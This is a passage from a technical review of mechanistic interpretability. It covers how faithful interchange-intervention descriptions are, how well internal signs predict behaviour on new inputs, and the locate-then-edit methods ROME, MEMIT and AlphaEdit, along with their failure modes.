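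On CausalGym, a benchmark of linguistic tasks, the median score of DAS is two to three times that of whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz studied 90 tasks and 14 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The usual DAS training objective rewards larger effects, and with it, DAS applied just before the output had a larger effect than whole-state patching on almost all tasks. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained DAS to match the network's own effect.

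When patching a single direction has a larger effect than patching the whole state, the direction is suspect but may still be faithful. In GPT-2 small, the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues judged faithful scored 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole-state patch. This gap was much smaller than the one for the MLP direction, and other experiments supported their judgment.

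### Too many descriptions pass

Even perfect scores may not single out one description. Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits in their small XOR network. They also tested two candidate algorithms on it with interchange interventions, and both reached 100% accuracy. Together, the two algorithms had 159 perfect mappings onto the network, not counting mappings that were just narrower versions of others.

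As the two hidden layers grew from two to five units each, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

Some of this variety is harmless, because a network may hold the same value in two places, and then two mappings of one algorithm can both be right. It is a bigger problem when two different algorithms both pass every swap. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of descriptions, at least up to four gates, which gives some hope for models that do many tasks. But in a larger network that Méloux and colleagues trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

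Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show what happens when the mapping can be as complicated as one likes. They prove that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that solves it, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- In every layer, some state would produce each possible output.
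- The network's parts can be put in an order that fits the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, since each input produces distinct activations in every layer, a complex enough mapping can recover the input from them, compute what the algorithm would do next, and select activations that lead to the right output. The mapping then performs the computation that the description attributes to the network.

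They also trained such mappings. In a three-layer network for a numerical version of the matching-pairs task, accuracy with rotations fell sharply in the third layer for two of the algorithms, but it did not fall with flexible non-linear mappings. From the rotation results alone, a researcher might conclude that the third layer no longer held the relevant values in a usable form. The non-linear mappings also reached over 80% accuracy on networks with random weights, in a task with two possible answers.

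Sutter and colleagues found more extreme results in language models, using the Mary-and-John task and Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The non-linear mappings reached 100% accuracy on untrained models, which cannot do the task. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but the most flexible mapping had nearly perfect accuracy from the start.

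### Narrowing the field

One remedy is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations. Accuracy with linear mappings followed the Pythia model's own progress much more closely, and Sutter and colleagues suggest using them where there is reason to think the network stores the relevant features linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model. It also describes small recurrent networks that clearly store sequences non-linearly, so the restriction may miss real mechanisms. The restriction also does not guarantee faithfulness, since the parasite features and the misleading direction in GPT-2 small both came from linear methods.

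Another remedy is to prefer the simplest description that passes. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this is enough. They see little reason to reject a completely different explanation just because it needs one more unit, and choosing the simplest did not narrow the candidates to one in their experiments. The simplest description can also be wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 + 59 through parallel pathways, even though carrying the 1 would be a simpler account.

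Benchmarks can test the methods themselves. InterpBench contains small transformers trained to follow known circuits, so researchers can check whether a method recovers the right one. These circuits may be tidier than any that ordinary training produces. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) compares methods on standard tasks in ordinary language models, where the full mechanism is unknown, so its scores depend on interventions. Tanyel and Ayvaz's results suggest caution with any ranking that rewards larger effects, although MIB includes whole-state patching as a baseline. An untrained network is another useful control, because any algorithm a method finds there was not learned by the network.

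The remaining option is to judge descriptions by their use. Any description that works may be enough for steering a model, but Lee and colleagues ask more of a description used to evaluate one. It should make claims that an experiment could disprove, give the same result when others repeat the work, and predict behaviour. The non-linear mappings for the Mary-and-John task failed to predict behaviour. Their accuracy was low when Sutter and colleagues tested them on names missing from the mappings' training data.

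## Predicting behaviour on new inputs

Researchers can test any description by studying a network's internals on familiar inputs, predicting its behaviour on unfamiliar ones, and then running it on those. The non-linear mappings for the Mary-and-John task failed this kind of test. Unlike an interchange intervention, the test changes only the input, just as users will.

### Two rules that fit the same brackets

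In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. The training data fitted two different rules, because every string either passed both or failed both. The counting rule accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. For example, "(())" passes both rules, and "))((()))" fails both because it has three opening brackets and five closing ones.

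Removing the last two brackets from "))((()))" makes the rules give different results. The shorter string, "))((()", has three opening and three closing brackets, so the counting rule accepts it, but the nesting rule rejects it because it starts with a closing bracket.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | ) | ) | ( | ( | ( | ) |
| Opening minus closing so far | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

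The string breaks the nesting rule at its first three positions, where the running total is negative. Li and colleagues tested every model on 1,000 such strings. A model should accept them all if it counts and reject them all if it checks nesting.

The models differed in depth, number of attention heads, weight decay and random seed. All of them scored at least 99% on familiar strings, but 66 accepted every new string and 28 rejected at least 90% of them. Only three of those 28 rejected every new string, so "follows the nesting rule" is approximately true of the other 25.

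Eighteen one-layer models instead accepted every new string that began with an opening bracket and rejected the rest. This shortcut would be right on only about 75% of familiar strings, so the models must have been using something else there. A description that matched the models perfectly on familiar strings would therefore have missed the rule they used on new ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut is left over from early training, because many other one-layer models seemed to pass through a similar phase.

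### Attention heads as a sign of the rule

The models classify each string at a marker after the last bracket, so Li and colleagues examined each head's attention from that marker to each position. They called a head hierarchical if its attention separated violations from other positions in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both. For "))((()", such a head might give a weight of 0.3 to each of the first three brackets and 0.03 to each of the rest.

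Nearly all hierarchical heads were of two types. A violation-detecting head always favours the violations. A sign-matching head favours them if the running total ends negative, and the other positions otherwise. For "))((()))", which ends at −2, it attends to the violations. For "))((()", which ends at 0, it attends to the last three brackets.

Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected most of the new strings. Only 68% of the models that rejected most new strings had such a head, so looking for one misses the other 32%. The 96% figure also partly reflects the training settings. Every two-layer model with the strongest weight decay learned the nesting rule, so a researcher could have predicted those results from the settings alone.

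Li and colleagues therefore compared three kinds of information on models they had held back. They scored each method by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

| Information used | Held-back models, settings seen before | Held-back models, new settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
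| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The training settings predicted behaviour best, except when the settings themselves were new, where they were nearly useless. The hierarchical heads still helped in that case, but so did a classifier that used general statistics, such as the largest attention weight, and no information about nesting. The hierarchical heads explain the prediction in a way a person can follow, but they don't make it more accurate.

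### When the sign works against the rule

To test whether the heads carried out the nesting rule, Li and colleagues made every head in a model spread its attention equally over all earlier positions. Models with violation-detecting heads then rejected fewer of the new strings, as one would expect if those heads supported the rule. Models with sign-matching heads rejected more, because those heads had been suppressing the rule even though their presence predicted it equally well. Ablating one head at a time gave the same pattern with smaller effects.

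The way the heads were sorted makes this result a little less strange. For the ablation comparison, Li and colleagues sorted heads by what they did on the new strings, but the predictions relied on what heads did on familiar ones. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on the new ones. When the researchers sorted heads by their behaviour on familiar strings instead, ablating either type tended to weaken the nesting rule.

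The ablations reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and their effects on familiar and new strings had a correlation of just 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits make up for the loss on familiar strings but are unreliable on new ones. The correlation may also be low partly because accuracy on familiar strings changed so little. Either way, the effect of ablating a head on familiar strings was a poor guide to its role on new ones. Lee and colleagues cite a related failure in a language model, where a "refusal" feature that researchers had found using chat conversations did not carry over to ordinary web text.

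Li and colleagues repeated the study with 79 larger transformers that turn English statements into questions. The models trained on sentences like "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", which becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model can get this right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front, because here they are the same word. The two rules give different questions for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance." Moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while moving the main clause's auxiliary gives the correct "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

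The sign in this case was an attention head in the first three layers that attends strongly to the main auxiliary, and 59 of the 79 models had one. Of those 59, 76% mostly moved the main auxiliary in the new sentences, and they made up 85% of all the models that did so. These figures imply that about 53 of the 79 models followed the main-auxiliary rule. The head is therefore a modestly useful predictor. A model with one has a 76% probability of following the rule, compared with 67% across all the models and about 40% for those without one. Ablating the heads changed behaviour on the new sentences by less than one percentage point on average, so they seem neither to support the rule nor to suppress it.

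### Checking whether the usual mechanism is at work

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. The experiments, mostly on Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, tested ways to predict whether the model's answer to an unfamiliar prompt was correct. The best predictors tested were internal features that cause the model's answers.

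Counterfactual simulation judges a model's answer to a new prompt by checking whether it came through a mechanism that researchers have already tested on familiar prompts. When the model names the country a city is in, for example, DAS can find activations that hold the country. Suppose a new prompt gives two example cities in Suriname and then asks about Kyoto. The method copies the country activations from this run into runs on familiar prompts that the model gets right, such as one about Toronto. If those runs now give "Japan" and the model had also answered "Japan" to the new prompt, its answer probably came through the usual mechanism. If it had answered "Suriname" instead, something else in the prompt probably overrode the mechanism.

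The score is the share of familiar runs that give the predicted output, so nine matches in ten runs would score 0.9. The method requires neither the correct answer nor examples of the model's mistakes. In principle it could miss an error where the model looks up the wrong country in the usual way, though it also did well on familiar city questions, with an AUROC of 0.924.

The second method, value probing, takes less compute. It trains a linear classifier on familiar prompts to read the value of the variable from the same activations. On a new prompt, it uses the classifier's confidence as the score. If the classifier gives "Japan" a probability of 0.98, the method predicts a correct answer. If the classifier gives "Japan" and "Suriname" similar probabilities, the method predicts a mistake.

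Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two that need no knowledge of the mechanism. The confidence method uses the probability the model gives its own output. The other method is a probe, a linear classifier trained on activations at the last token of the prompt to tell right answers from wrong ones. They tested every method on five tasks, with two kinds of changed prompt for each. The table gives AUROC for one change per task, using the best-scoring version of the confidence method.

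| Task | Change to the prompt | Confidence | Last-token probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the name that is not repeated | Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Say whether a price is in a range | Different currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Name a city's country | Both example cities from one country | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
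| Answer multiple-choice questions | Extra option saying "The correct answer is A" | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| Obey an instruction not to discuss Harry Potter | Rephrased request | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes and raised the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. It lost on one of the two Harry Potter changes, scoring 0.860 on longer passages while confidence scored 0.931. Its lead was small on multiple-choice questions, which cover subjects from abstract algebra to international law. The only mechanism researchers could use there was the one for choosing among options.

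Good results on familiar inputs can be misleading. In the price task, the last-token probe scored 0.955 on familiar prompts but only 0.627 after the currency changed. Moving the probe to the activations that hold the causal variables only raised this to 0.693, so finding the right place in the network was not enough. A method that checked whether the mechanism was working did much better than the probe there, which had learned the activation patterns typical of correct answers.

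Some activations in early layers strongly affected the output but were poor predictors of whether the model's answer was right. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model computes those values easily whether or not its final answer is correct. They suggest that when two locations do equally well in interchange interventions, researchers should prefer the one that better predicts correctness.

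### Do the two studies conflict?

The two studies mostly answer different questions. Li and colleagues compared many models and asked which rule each had learned. In such a comparison, a sign can be informative without causing the behaviour. Their example is red hair, which studies have linked to a person's response to painkillers although hair colour does not affect how the drugs act. Huang and colleagues compared many inputs to one model and asked when a known mechanism would fail. A feature that accompanies the mechanism on familiar inputs without being part of it may not accompany it on new ones, so it makes sense that causal features predict failures better.

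The studies conflict over Huang and colleagues' claim that only features the model uses can reliably signal its behaviour. The sign-matching heads are evidence against this claim, because they reliably signalled a rule that they suppressed. Some of Huang and colleagues' own results are weaker evidence against it. When the example cities came from one country, activations outside the causal variable still predicted correctness with a score of 0.837. Li and colleagues describe the split between prediction and cause as proof that such cases exist, not as a general result.

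A description can therefore predict behaviour on new inputs without being faithful. Some unfaithful descriptions do fail on new inputs, as the first section's claim that a unit checks pairs of inputs did on fractional inputs. But "models with these heads tend to reject badly nested strings" is true and useful, even if the heads don't cause the rejection. It can't guide editing, however, because removing the sign-matching heads to weaken the nesting rule would strengthen it.

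The two approaches also have different requirements. Li and colleagues trained hundreds of models and tested them on the new inputs to learn what a sign means, but nobody has that many versions of a leading commercial model. Counterfactual simulation needs only one model, but somebody must first work out the mechanism, and the new inputs must still require it. Huang and colleagues chose changes that left the task the same, such as typing errors and different currencies.

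### A model of orbits without Newton's law

Sometimes the description comes from outside the network. For example, people might describe a model that predicts the motion of planets almost perfectly as having learned the law of gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a description holds by training a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems it had not seen.

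Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. A model that tracked these quantities should need little further training to predict forces. Vafa and colleagues trained their model on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then trained it on the sizes of forces in 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe its predictions.

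The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. In one sample the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. In another it was proportional to sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

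The strange formulas are better evidence of what the model lacked than of what it had. Symbolic regression always returns a formula, so one like cos(cos(2.19m₁)) may only mean that no short formula described the predictions well. The formulas also describe the model after its extra training on forces, not the calculation it originally used for orbits. That calculation may not have needed forces, because the simulation left out the pull of the planets on one another. Every orbit was therefore an ellipse, which can be described without forces, as Kepler did before Newton.

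Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello, where a model sees a list of moves and predicts a legal next one. They trained models further on small artificial tasks in which the answer depended only on the board position. A model that represents the board should then treat two games alike if they have reached the same position. On this measure, where 1 is perfect, a transformer that had already learned to predict moves scored 0.703, and one without that earlier training scored 0.708. Another kind of network, which they trained to reconstruct the board, often produced a wrong position that still had the right legal moves. "It tracks which moves are legal" may describe these models better than "it tracks the board", although the two are hard to tell apart from the moves alone.

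The orbit result may reflect the training setup more than transformers in general. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that a proper map of space does not fully emerge under this setup, and attributes the failure to missing built-in assumptions, including spatial smoothness. It also reports that how much past motion a transformer can use controls which model of the world it learns.

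### A competition to predict fragile answers

These studies used small models, simple tasks or both. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to test prediction on hard mathematics. The competition builds on the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), a contest for AI systems. Each entry receives a problem, a model that solves it and a type of change to the problem, and must predict whether the model will still solve most of the changed versions.

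To make those versions, mathematicians turned the solution to each problem into a short program, so organisers can change the numbers and calculate the new answer. Other versions have renamed variables, irrelevant facts, typing errors or a missing condition that leaves the problem with no solution. The plan was for 180 problems and at least eight models, with 30 unpublished problems reserved for the final test.

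In the organisers' trials, rephrasing one problem cut GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to 60%, and typing errors in another cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 60% to 30%. The published accuracies are all multiples of 10%, which suggests about ten attempts at each version. If so, a fall from six correct answers to three could easily be due to chance. The organisers say they will leave out cases that are not clear-cut.

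They also tested two simple baselines on an 8-billion-parameter model, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. A probe on the model's activations at the last input token reached 58.37% (±7.5), and a classifier that used signs of the model's confidence during its reasoning reached 69.23% (±10.13). The probe's margin over chance is only slightly larger than its uncertainty. Neither baseline describes how the model solves the problem, and the rules also allow entries that use only a model's outputs. A high score would therefore show that fragile answers are predictable, but it would be evidence for the value of interpretability only if methods that use the model's internals did better than methods that don't.

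The AIMO Interpretability Challenge website listed an entry deadline of 25 October 2026 and a workshop on 11 December. The organisers had planned to publish the final ranking on 1 December, but no official results appear to be public as of 5 December. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026), a November paper on predicting, without robustness labels, which answers are robust, uses the competition's data and starter code.

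## Editing a stored fact

As with the sign-matching heads, a description can predict a network's behaviour and still mislead someone who uses it to edit the network. Researchers have tested editing most thoroughly on single facts, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. Some of the facts a language model learns in training are wrong or go out of date. Retraining a large model to correct one fact is too expensive, so researchers look for where the model seems to store the fact and change the weights there, an approach called locate-then-edit.

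After a successful edit, the model gives the new answer even when someone rephrases the question. Unrelated answers stay the same, a requirement known as locality. Facts that depend on the edited one should also change, and these further changes are called ripple effects. For example, if France moved its capital to Lyon, its government would presumably sit there too.

### An MLP block as a memory

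An MLP block multiplies its input x by one matrix, applies a simple function f such as ReLU, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote this as a sum over the block's units:

output = f(x · k₁)v₁ + f(x · k₂)v₂ + … 

Each unit's incoming weights form a key k, which determines the inputs the unit responds to. Its outgoing weights form a value v, which the unit adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation.

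Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 units in a 16-layer language model and had graduate students read the 25 pieces of text that activated each one most. The students found at least one pattern for every unit. For example, one unit responded to text that stopped partway through a time range, such as "between 3 pm and 7". The values were harder to interpret. In the top six layers, the word that a value promoted most matched the next word in the unit's most activating text up to 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% by chance. Hundreds of units were usually active at once, and in at least 68% of cases the block's top word was not the top word of any single unit.

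Editing methods mostly use a second version of this idea, which *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) contrasts with the first. In this version, the key k is the full list of the block's unit activations, and the second matrix, W, turns it into the value Wk. The key represents a subject, such as the Space Needle, and the value represents what the model recalls about it, such as its city. To edit the fact, these methods change W so that the same key gives a different value.

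### Causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find the right block. The method runs the model three times. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the first run uses the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", and the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The second run adds random noise to the words "The Space Needle", which reduces the probability to 0.001. The third run keeps the noise but restores some activations to their values from the first run. If the probability recovers, those activations carry information about the fact.

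Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the original state at the last token of the name, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. They concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the end of its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the sentence.

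### The ROME update

The same paper introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), from which most later locate-then-edit methods descend. It edits one fact in three steps:

1. **Find the key.** Run several texts that end with the subject's name through the model, and average the block's activations at the last token of the name. The average is k\*. The texts start with different random words so that the key does not depend on one context.
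2. **Find the new value.** Use gradient descent to find a value v\* that makes the model give the new answer when the block outputs it at that token. A penalty discourages changes to how the model completes "The Space Needle is a", so that it remains a tower.
3. **Change the matrix.** Replace W with W + Δ, where

Δ = (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text. The factor v\* − Wk\* is the difference between the new value and the old one, and the rest of the formula determines how much of that difference the edit adds to the output for each other key. The edited matrix has the smallest total squared error on the sampled keys of any matrix that maps k\* exactly to v\*.

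The edit can be checked by hand on a memory with two numbers per key. Suppose W is the identity matrix, so every key gives itself as its value, and the sampled keys are spread evenly, so C is the identity too. If the key (1, 0) should now give (0, 1), the gap between the new value and the old one is (−1, 1), and the new matrix has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

| Key | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|
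| (1, 0), the edited fact | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |

The key (0, 1) is perpendicular to the edited key, so its value stays the same. The key (0.6, 0.8) overlaps with the edited key by 0.6, so its value moves by 60% of the gap. Locality therefore depends on how much the keys of different subjects overlap.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their dataset of 21,919 false statements. One is that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. After ROME inserted this claim into GPT-2 XL, the model wrote that Curie had collaborated with "a fellow physician", but its account of another physicist, Robert Millikan, did not change. Over 7,500 edits, the new answer became more probable than the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when they rephrased the question. For similar subjects whose facts should not have changed, the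 correct answer was more probable than the false one in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reduced that figure to 40.4%.

This test is lenient because the new answer only has to be more probable than the old one, even if the model would output something else. Even the unedited model passed it 22.2% of the time. Meng and colleagues also note that the edits work in only one direction. Changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is in" does not change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", which needs its own edit.

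### Editing thousands of facts

ROME edits one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to large batches with a method called MEMIT. With the new keys as the columns of K₁ and their gaps as the columns of R, the update is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹,

where C₀ is the summary of existing keys multiplied by a chosen weight. MEMIT balances new facts against old ones instead of forcing each new value exactly. In the example above, with C₀ as the identity, the key (1, 0) moves only halfway, to (0.5, 0.5), and (0.6, 0.8) moves to (0.3, 1.1). MEMIT also spreads each change over several layers.

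The paper tested both methods on 10,000 facts in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. After the edits with MEMIT, the model gave the new answer to 96.7% of the edited questions and 89.7% of rephrased ones, and its accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 27.0% to 26.6%. When the researchers made the same edits one after another with ROME, the model gave the new answer to 21.0% of the edited questions and 19.6% of rephrased ones, and its accuracy on unrelated questions fell to 0.9%.

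*AlphaEdit* (2024) adds a guarantee that an edit will not change the values of a chosen sample of keys. It allows only changes that are perpendicular to all of those keys. If the protected key is (0.6, 0.8), the only direction left is (0.8, −0.6). Ignoring a penalty on the size of the change, the new matrix has rows (0, 0.75) and (1, 0.25). It sends (1, 0) to (0, 1), as the edit requires, and leaves the value of (0.6, 0.8) unchanged. However, the key (0, 1), whose value ROME left unchanged, now gives (0.75, 0.25). If both of these keys were protected, no edit would be possible. Real blocks have thousands of dimensions, which leaves much more room for edits, but the guarantee still covers only the protected keys.

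Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the method's main scores. After 2,000 CounterFact edits, Llama-3-8B gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 99.3% of cases, and in 93.4% when the questions were rephrased. But the score for similar subjects fell from 89.5% to 69.0%, which means the method's guarantee must not have covered many of the facts about those subjects.

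The method also worked well on Qwen2.5-3B but reached only 45.3% on Google's Gemma-2-2B. Gemma rescales each MLP block's output before adding it to the residual stream, while the update assumes no rescaling. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that this mismatch caused the low score. They report a similar failure on Microsoft's Phi-3, but there the score was already 46.4% before any edit, compared with 8% to 22% for the models in the original study. The test barely distinguished old answers from new ones in Phi-3, so the Phi-3 result is poor evidence about the method.

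### Does tracing show where to edit?

Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing barely helps predict how well a ROME edit will work in GPT-J. They were testing whether editing works best in the layer where a fact is stored. For 652 facts that GPT-J knew, they compared how strongly each layer showed up in causal tracing with how well a ROME edit at that layer worked for the same fact. The correlation was close to zero in most layers and slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the usual place to edit GPT-J. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

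Edits succeed at almost any layer, including layers where tracing shows little sign of the fact. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so much of the variation probably comes from failures at that layer. The 94.7% figure therefore does not mean that researchers must choose the layer carefully.

Tracing does seem to work on average. Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL at many layers and tokens, and the edits generalised best in the middle layers at the end of the subject's name, roughly the location tracing had identified. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing reveals something about how models store facts. They designed an editing task that closely matches tracing, in which the edit has to restore the right answer despite noise in the subject. Tracing did predict success on this task, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than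 choosing the layer by tracing each fact.

Tracing results for a single fact can also change with the wording of the prompt. Benz and colleagues traced the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL using three differently worded prompts and identified layers 16, 12 and 20.

An edit can succeed at a layer that does not store the fact, because every block adds to the residual stream and a strong enough signal from one layer can override a fact stored in another. Benz and colleagues give an example consistent with this. When GPT-2 XL completes "Elon Musk was born in", candidates related to South Africa first appear in its top ten at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17, "Germany" is already the top candidate by layer 24. The edited model gives the intended answer but seems to reach it by a different route. This is only one example, but it suggests that a successful edit is weak evidence of where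 the model stored the fact.

### "Is" and "is not"

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested whether edited models had learned a new fact or just a new word to produce. They applied nine methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 2,000 edits from each of four datasets. One edit changed the completion of "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" from "French" to "English". They then gave the edited model the same sentence ending in "is not", where "English" would contradict the edit. The table shows how often Llama gave exactly the new answer, as a range over the nine methods.

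| Dataset | After "is" | After "is not" |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 95.6–98.4% | 66.9–76.7% |
| ZsRE | 93.6–96.4% | 83.0–88.6% |
| MQuAKE | 77.9–96.7% | 52.4–64.9% |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 65.1–78.3% | 4.2–8.2% |

On the first three datasets, the edited models usually gave the new answer in both cases. The reverse experiment had a similar result. After Multi-CounterFact edits such as one stating that Darrieux's language "is not English", Llama completed the positive sentence with the rejected answer 75.6% to 86.4% of the time.

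Liu and colleagues also asked edited models whether the new statement was true or false. On Multi-CounterFact, Qwen gave the new answer 93.4% of the time after MEMIT edits, but judged the matching statement true only 37.3% of the time.

This is partly because a language model processes words in order. When it reaches "Darrieux", it has not yet processed "is" or "is not", so the key is identical in both sentences and the edited block returns the same value. Putting the negation before the name might change the key, but these methods average the key over random preceding words to reduce the effect of context.

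However, this cannot be the whole explanation. An unedited model also processes "Darrieux" before reading "not", so later layers have to handle the negation with or without an edit. The Wiki-CounterFact results suggest that they sometimes can, and contradict the paper's statement that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets.

Gradient descent may explain more of the failure. It optimizes the new value only to make "English" the next word, so the value may push that word into the output without representing the fact that English is Darrieux's language. The low true-or-false scores and the early appearance of "Germany" in GPT-2 XL fit this account. Liu and colleagues hold a similar view and compare edits to adversarial attacks, tiny changes to an input that make a network give a wrong answer. But their main results don't show how often the unedited models give the old answer after "is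 not", so we can't tell how much of the failure comes from editing and how much from the models' existing trouble with negation.

### Edits that damage the whole model

Some edits damage far more than a few neighbouring facts. Benz and colleagues used ROME to make GPT-2 XL complete "China is located on the continent of" with "Antarctica". This single edit raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, about 50-fold.

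Earlier work had found that ROME can cause such collapses when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt. Benz and colleagues' other two edits, one with "Sri Lanka" at the start and one with "Germany" in the middle, did no comparable harm. The collapse comes from the denominator of the ROME formula. For the China edit, the denominator and the size of the update were each about a thousand times outside their normal ranges. In the two-number example, the denominator was 1. If it had been 0.001, the key (0.6, 0.8) would have given (−599.4, 600.8).

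Damage can also build up over many edits. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that repeatedly edited models decline slowly and then collapse suddenly. It also found that models edited with MEMIT decline for longer before collapsing than those edited with ROME, and better withstand single destabilising edits.

The number of separate updates matters as well as the number of facts. In *SUIT*, Park, Kim and Jo (2025) edited 1,000 facts in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When they applied MEMIT in batches of 100, the model gave 76.2% of the new answers. When they applied it to one fact at a time, the model gave none of them and also lost all the neighbouring facts they tested.

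AlphaEdit lasts longer, though not indefinitely. Suresh and Hariharan extended their tests from 2,000 edits to 10,000. After 5,000 edits, the new answer beat the old one only 48% to 49% of the time in all four models they tested, which is about chance. By 10,000 edits, Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had fallen from about 0.6 to about 0.1. Although none of the edits concerned refusals, its score on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones, dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits.

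GPT-J's success rate fell to 48.3% at 5,000 edits and then rose to 97.8% at 10,000, which is hard to believe because further edits would not normally repair a broken model. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is an error in the evaluation. Such an error may also explain the low scores at 5,000 edits, so the exact number of edits at which the model breaks is uncertain. The decline on general tests is more convincing because they measured it at every thousand edits.

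They also found that models produced incoherent text after AlphaEdit edits, even though the usual scores stayed high. Part of the cause was a fault in the published code for generating text. Working around it seemed to fix the output of unedited models but not of edited ones. By contrast, Park and colleagues found that a standard fluency score barely changed after 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama-3, falling from 634.9 to 633.6. That score mainly detects repetition, so it could miss other kinds of incoherence.

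### Reducing the overlap between keys

The two-number example suggests that an edit will disturb other facts in proportion to their overlap with it. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, found a similar pattern in real models. They measured how similar the model's internal states were for two facts, then edited one fact and recorded how much the model's output changed for the other. Across three models and five editing methods, the rank correlation between similarity and disturbance ranged from 0.70 to 0.92, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for an earlier measure based on gradients. The researchers chose pairs with a wide range of disturbances, which probably makes the correlations higher than they would be for random pairs. An editor could still use the measure to choose which facts to check, including ones on unrelated topics.

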